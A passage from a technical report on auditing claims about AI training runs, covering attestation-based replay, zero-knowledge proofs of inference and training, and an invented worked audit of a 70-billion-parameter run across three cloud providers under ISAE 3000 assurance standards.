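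1. The trainer runs the job on ordinary chips and divides it into blocks. One block might cover layers 5 to 8 of the model during steps 17 to 24.
2. The trainer commits to the values at the edges of each block. These include the activations and gradients that pass in and out at every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the beginning and end.
3. After the run, the client picks some blocks. A program in protected hardware checks each block's values against the commitments, recomputes the block, and reports whether the results agree within a tolerance.

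An attestation confirms that the client's chosen program is doing the checking. Each block is small enough for that program to check, and neighbouring blocks share the values at their common edge, so any block the trainer invents must still match the next one.

With blocks of four layers and eight steps, fine-tuning took 21% longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 17% longer for one with 14 billion. Checking one block took 48 seconds for the smaller model and 78 seconds for the larger one. The larger model needed 206 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, 100 million examples would need about 10 million GB, so the design suits fine-tuning much better than a large training run.

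AFTUNE mainly helps verify the completion and origin claims. If a trainer skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of exposing it. Smaller changes are much harder to catch. If the trainer altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks would have only a 50% chance of exposing it.

Jin and colleagues expect few false alarms, because the tampering they tested changed the weights far more than rounding does. They probably underestimate false alarms in long runs, since a faulty chip can also change a result by much more than rounding. An auditor should investigate a failed block like any other failed replay. AFTUNE also inherits the weaknesses of its protected hardware, so its check proves nothing if an attacker can break into the protected area.

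### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For a training run, the statement would be roughly that the trainer has starting weights, data and settings that match given commitments, and that running the agreed program on them for 100,000 steps produces weights that match a final commitment. If the final commitment also matched the delivered file, the proof would establish both the completion and origin claims.

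The proof would support the compute claim less directly. The auditor could count the FLOP the agreed program needs, but the proof wouldn't show which chips performed them or what else those chips did. Song makes a similar point about inference, where a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which chips ran it.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a list of random numbers, r, and test whether

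A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost never pass. But the test relies on exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers, and the proof applies to that version. Producing the proof also takes far more work than checking it, because the trainer must commit to a huge number of intermediate values.

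FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produces such proofs for inference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights. One H100 can process about 110 tokens per second while producing the proofs. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), running the model with proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running it normally. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

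FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't cover random choices between possible next tokens. It also proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that this version's preferred next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 7% to 9% of positions, and that by default a proof covers only one generated token.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies. For models with about 30 billion weights, it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model normally. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights.

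Training is much harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the optimizer, and because the weights change at every step. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but can then reuse that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. With the same method, a training run of 100,000 steps would need a new commitment at every step, which would take about 65,000 hours before any proving began.

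Even if proving a training run took only 70 times as much computing as the run itself, a proof for Llama 3.1 405B would need about 2.2 billion chip-hours. That would occupy the original 16,384 chips for 15 years. Proving only the 3% sample from the earlier spot-check example would take about 65 million chip-hours, twice as many as the whole run used.

Researchers have proved training steps only on a much smaller scale. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, review these systems:

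| System | What it proves | Model size | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training of an image model | Tens of millions of weights | Not given in the review |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 13 billion weights, mostly fixed | About 250 seconds on an A100 |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 100,000 such steps would take one chip about 290 days, and VeriLoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights.

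Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a method that requires less computation than proving the whole run. During training, the trainer commits to intermediate results from every layer, while network taps fingerprint the traffic between machines. Without the taps, a trainer could commit to consistent results from a run that never happened. The auditor then picks a step at random, the trainer repeats it on ordinary chips, and a proof shows that randomly chosen values follow from the committed data and settings. The proof would reproduce the chips' rounding, so the trainer wouldn't need a whole-number version of the model.

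Checking 4,605 randomly chosen values would almost certainly expose an error that affected at least 1% of all values. If only one value in a million were wrong, the chance of detecting the error would be about 0.5%. Like a spot-check, the method would probably miss a small, deliberate change.

The system doesn't exist yet, and a usable prototype is estimated to be about 36 months away. The system is projected to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Thirteen open problems remain, including how to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.

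They regard the proof of a backward pass as the riskiest part, and say that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million weights or more. This seems inconsistent with their own description of zkDL. They may mean a proof that reproduces the chips' actual rounding, which zkDL doesn't attempt.

The table compares the four sources as they stand in late 2026.

| Source | What it could show | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Readiness |
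|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical measurement | Whether chips did undeclared work, but not which model they trained | Its own probe, the reference recordings and site security | Tested on one chip with a small model |
| Network taps | What data entered and left a site, and all three claims if the auditor can replay the work | Its own taps and computers, and site security | Detailed designs and a software simulation |
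| Attestation | Which software a chip loaded, and completion and origin when combined with replay | The chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access | Available on some chips; AFTUNE tested on models of up to 14 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Completion and origin, and the FLOP that the declared program needs | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Working prototypes for inference; only small models or add-ons for training |

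## A worked audit of a run on three clouds

The case below is invented, but its failure rates and auditing rules come from published sources. A trainer claims to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.36 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The trainer used 8,192 H100 chips, 4,096 at provider A and 2,048 each at B and C. A client hired the auditor before the run began, so the trainer submitted its commitments on time and all three providers agreed to send their records.

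The run used DiLoCo, with 16 replicas of 512 chips. Each replica trained alone for 500 steps of a million tokens each, then waited for the others and exchanged updates. After 1,000 of these rounds, the replicas had processed 8 trillion tokens in total. The trainer measured utilisation at 40% while the run was working, including during exchanges. At that utilisation, the run needs 288 hours (12 days), or 2.36 million chip-hours.

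### The extra chip-hours

The providers' invoices add up to 2.6 million chip-hours, 10% more than the calculation gives. The auditor divides the billed hours into those before, during and after the run, using the reservation times from the providers and the times of the first and last steps from the trainer's logs.

| Use | Chip-hours | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 40% utilisation (288 hours × 8,192 chips) | 2,359,296 | Token counts and step times |
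| Stoppages during the run (14 hours × 8,192) | 114,688 | Gaps between steps in the logs |
| Set-up and final copying (10 hours × 8,192) | 81,920 | Providers' power and traffic readings |
| Seven spare servers (312 hours × 56) | 17,472 | Providers' power readings |
| Early start at provider C (13 hours × 2,048) | 26,624 | None |
| Total | 2,600,000 | Invoices |

The spare servers are normal. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance estimates the chance of several machines failing together and keeps enough spares for all but the worst 1% of cases. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 1,024 servers would average 2.4 failures a day, and seven spares would be enough on 99% of days. ByteDance's spares wait in a low-power sleep mode, so a spare that drew full power all week would need explaining.

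The bill is weaker evidence of the stoppages, because an uninterrupted run at 2.17 seconds per step instead of 2.07 would have lasted the same 302 hours and produced the same bill. The logged step times rule out this slower run, because they stay close to 2.07 seconds, with gaps that add up to 14 hours.

The trainer says it used the 13 early hours at provider C for tests and has since deleted the logs. The run started from random weights that the trainer had committed to, so those hours can't have trained this model directly. But the chips could have generated training data for it. Even at the practical ceiling of 80% of peak, they could have done only 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.3% of the claimed total.

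### Three interruptions instead of 28

At the rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for Meta, 1,024 servers would have about 28 interruptions in 12 days. The trainer's job log lists three. If failures are independent, the chance of three or fewer at that rate is about 3 in a billion. Even at the lowest rate in the earlier comparison of clusters, 1.4 per 1,000 servers per day, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. The providers' servers would have to fail at less than half that lowest rate for the chance of three or fewer interruptions to reach 5%.

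So luck is a poor explanation, but there are several innocent ones.

| Explanation | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The log covers only restarts of the whole job, and single replicas restarted on their own | Each replica's own log, matched to the providers' records of failed servers |
| The software carried on with fewer chips | A list of the chips that worked at each step |
| The scheduler retried the job under the same job number | The scheduler's restart count |
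| Engineers logged some failures as planned updates | The database of code changes, and provider fault reports from the same minutes |
| Some of the log is lost | The codes the trainer sent to the auditor each night |
| The servers really were unusually reliable | The providers' failure totals for other jobs in the same weeks |

Large companies' systems already work in several of these ways. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. When some of the chips failed, Google's software lost only tens of seconds and continued with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that retrying resolved 22.7% of failures. ByteDance also holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure, for up to a day by default, and installs them during the restart, so an engineer could honestly log a restart caused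 by a failure as an update.

The bill already suggests that the log is incomplete. The three logged interruptions lasted 40 minutes each, so they account for only two of the 14 lost hours. Another 25 interruptions would have to average 29 minutes to account for the rest, which is believable.

The providers' records list 27 server faults during the run. Three match the log for the job as a whole, which was the only log the trainer had sent the auditor. The other 24 match stoppages of single replicas, which averaged half an hour and held up the whole run because the other replicas had to wait. The auditor notes that the job log omitted these stoppages but accepts the explanation, because the records confirming it came from the providers.

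### One failed segment

A segment is the work of one replica between two exchanges, so the run has 16,000 segments. After the trainer closes the record, the auditor draws 300 of them, enough for a 95% chance of including a false one if 1% are false. The auditor rents 512 H100s from provider B, using its own account, and replays the segments in about 86 hours of computing. That is 44,000 chip-hours, or 1.9% of what the training took. The trainer had fixed the order of operations, which makes an exact replay possible, and 299 segments match to the last bit, but one from a replica at provider C does not.

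The auditor first measures the size of the mismatch, using the formula from Nguyen and colleagues:

error = distance from replayed to committed weights / distance the replay moved the weights

The resulting error is 0.004. An invented segment whose weights never moved would have an error of 1, and the partly invented segment that passed in their tests had an error of 0.58. The trainer is therefore unlikely to have skipped much of the work. The result doesn't rule out a small deliberate change to the weights. It also doesn't distinguish rounding from a faulty chip, since Altenbernd and colleagues note that silent corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise.

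That leaves four possible causes: a numerical difference between honest computations, a faulty chip, a software error, or a false record. The auditor works through them in this order:

1. Check the inputs again. The auditor may have loaded the wrong driver, data or code version.
2. Replay the segment on the same chips, then on other H100s, preferably at provider C. If the replays disagree with each other, the cause is probably rounding or a fault in the auditor's own hardware. If they agree with each other but not with the trainer, something was different in the original run.
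3. Replay it with the software versions that the trainer used just before and just after. If one of them reproduces the committed weights, the trainer probably recorded the wrong version.
4. Replay more segments, chosen for comparison. Failures that follow one server suggest a faulty chip. Failures that begin on one date across many servers suggest a software change. Failures that follow certain data suggest a bug in the data program, or data that the trainer swapped.
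5. Ask the provider what happened to the suspect server afterwards.

ByteDance's engineers also try the simpler tests first. They run hardware diagnostics, restart the job, and undo recent code changes before replaying the work on groups of machines, which only 1.23% of failures required. They mainly want to resume the run, so if a restart works, they can treat the fault as temporary. An auditor can't stop there, because a successful retry doesn't explain the original mismatch.

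The symptom alone is a poor guide to the cause. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, infrastructure caused 21 illegal memory accesses and users' code caused 41, but infrastructure caused three times as many cases of invalid numbers as users' code did.

If provider C still has the replica's 64 servers, ByteDance's group test can find a persistent fault in two rounds. The tester numbers the servers from 0 to 63 and arranges them in eight rows of eight. Each row runs a smaller version of the job in the first round, and each column does so in the second. If row 5 and column 3 give wrong results, counting from 0, the faulty server is number 5 × 8 + 3 = 43. The test assumes that only one server is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption, and it won't find a fault that doesn't recur.

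In the invented case, the second and third replays agree with the first, and using neighbouring software versions doesn't change the result. The logs show that a spare server joined the replica three hours before the failed segment and stayed for 20 hours. The auditor replays all 69 segments that the server worked on, and 12 fail. The auditor also replays 60 segments from the same replica at other times and 60 from other replicas during the same 20 hours, and none fail.

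Provider C's records then show that the server failed a test after the trainer returned it. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that tests servers this way, partly by running a short training job whose correct results it already knows. The server could have passed such a test and still been faulty.

A false record is the hardest cause to establish, because a trainer who can't reproduce a result may have invented it or may have had an intermittent fault. The auditor needs positive evidence of falsification, and the best would be to reproduce the committed weights exactly with data or settings different from the ones the trainer declared.

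### What one mismatch means

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious the auditor should have been after the first 300 replays, before looking any further:

P(false record | one failure) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability of a false record before the replays, a is the chance of exactly one failure in 300 if the record is false, and b is the same chance if it is honest. The auditor assumes that p is 5%, that a false record contains 1% invented segments, and that an invented segment always fails. Hardware faults spoil other segments independently, at a rate f. Then

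b = 300 × f × (1 − f)^299

and a has the same form, with f replaced by 0.01 + 0.99f.

| Honest fault rate per segment (f) | One failure if honest (b) | One failure if false (a) | Probability of a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 14.8% | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9% | 14.6% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.2% | 12.1% | 3% |

The same mismatch can raise the probability that the record is false or slightly lower it. In the last row the probability falls from 5% to 3%, because a record with 1% invented segments would usually have produced about three failures, not one. The result also depends on how much the trainer invented. If a false record contained only one invented segment in 300, the probability in the middle row would be 40%.

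Published fault rates don't settle which row is right. Google's replays found real corruption in about 0.015% of Gemini 2.5's steps. That run used at least two groups of 8,960 chips, so the equivalent rate for segments of 500 steps on 512 chips is at most about 1 in 500. ByteDance's average of one incident per 1.9 million chip-hours gives about 1 in 13,000.

Both figures count only corruption that the companies caught. A trainer usually redoes a step when it catches an error, so that error never reaches the committed record. The auditor needs the rate of missed corruption, which nobody knows. Xia and colleagues built a detector that caught 71% of the faults they inserted into one small model and 63% of those in another. For faults that changed only ten values, it caught 43% and 41%. A trainer whose checks caught 43% of faults would miss about 1.3 for every one it caught. The auditor should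 therefore report a range of probabilities.

The server's later history is much more informative. Suppose the auditor starts from the middle row's 21% probability of a false record. If the server was faulty, the provider's test had perhaps a 40% chance of showing it, since ByteDance's synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective chips. If the record was false and the server was still healthy at the time, the chance that it later failed was perhaps 0.2%, based on the seven servers out of about 4,000 that Meta linked to bad numerical results. The failed test is about 230 times as likely if the server was faulty as if the record was false, so the probability of a false record drops to about 0.1%.

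This works only because the auditor had already used the replays to identify one server. If the auditor had known only which replica was involved and searched the histories of all 64 servers, there would have been an 11% chance of finding one that later failed, even if the record was false. Finding one would then have lowered the probability only to about 6%. The auditor should therefore identify the suspect server from the replays before opening the provider's repair records.

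### Writing the findings

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the usual international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts. A newer standard replaces it for sustainability reports (IAASB, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025), but it still applies to a claim about AI training. Amended rules on using outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). They matter here because an accounting firm would probably hire engineers to do the replays.

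The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only whether anything found suggests a material error. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares reasonable assurance to an audit of financial statements and limited assurance to a review of them.

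The IAASB treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement, and neither level corresponds to a percentage. The 95% from the sampling formula and the 0.1% from Bayes' rule therefore inform the conclusion but don't determine it. Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) propose four assurance levels designed for AI companies, but those levels apply to claims about safety and security.

The auditor can give a separate conclusion on each claim, with different levels of assurance. The client asked for reasonable assurance on completion and compute, and limited assurance on origin. The standard also requires suitable criteria, and no accepted ones exist for training runs, so the contract has to supply them. This contract allows a 5% error in compute, counts only steps that reached the final model, and accepts hardware faults if the trainer discloses them.

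The auditor's report concludes: "In our opinion, the trainer's statement that the run processed 8 trillion tokens under the agreed settings is fairly stated in all material respects." The report describes the faulty server, which spoiled 12 of the 16,000 segments, and the 24 interruptions missing from the job log. It explains that the auditor tested only a sample and would probably have missed a single altered segment.

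On compute, the auditor writes, "In our opinion, the trainer's figure of 3.36 × 10^24 FLOP is accurate to within 5%." The missing test logs don't change this, because those 13 hours could have added at most 2.3%. The conclusion covers only the three named providers, and the auditor states that they have not looked for a fourth.

The origin claim has weaker support. The trainer delivered a version of the model converted to 8 bits per weight and has lost the conversion settings, so the auditor can't repeat the conversion. The last checkpoint matches its commitment, the delivered weights closely resemble that checkpoint's, and the test scores agree. The auditor writes, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the delivered model came from a different run." This comparison could have missed light fine-tuning after the run. The auditor's report has to include a list of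 the work done and a statement that this level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

If the client had ordered reasonable assurance on origin, the auditor could not have relabelled the weaker finding as limited assurance. When evidence is missing and its effect could be material, the auditor's options under the standard are to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. It would be easier for the trainer to convert the committed checkpoint again while the auditor watches, and deliver the new file instead.

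### What a missing record permits

The job log left out 24 interruptions, but the providers' records and the replicas' logs recorded them. Under the standard, a gap in one record does not count as a limitation if the auditor can get the evidence another way.

If nothing replaces the missing record, the auditor should work out the most that the gap could have changed the compute figure. The 13 hours at provider C could not have changed it by the 5% that the contract allowed. If the contract had allowed only 1%, the auditor would have needed a qualified conclusion, which approves the figure "except for" the possible effect of those hours. The trainer's signed statement that it was only running tests would not have removed the need for that qualification, because under the standard such statements cannot replace other evidence.

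If the trainer had lost every checkpoint and commitment, the invoices would still show that it rented the chips, but the auditor could not tell whether the run finished as specified. The auditor should then issue a disclaimer, which declines to give a conclusion, because an adverse conclusion, that the claim is wrong, requires evidence of an error.

The auditor should also consider why the logs are missing. The standard distinguishes records destroyed by accident from limits that the audited company imposes, and it lets an auditor treat a refusal as evidence. To test the trainer's explanation for the deleted test logs, the auditor can ask for its deletion schedule and check whether it deleted test logs from other projects at the same age. If the trainer deleted only these logs, or deleted them after the auditor asked for them, the auditor should trust its other records less.

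The auditor can report an error without deciding whether the trainer lied, because the standard defines misstatements to include both intentional and unintentional ones. If the auditor suspects fraud, the standard requires the auditor to consider whether to tell the client or others, separately from the conclusion on the claim.
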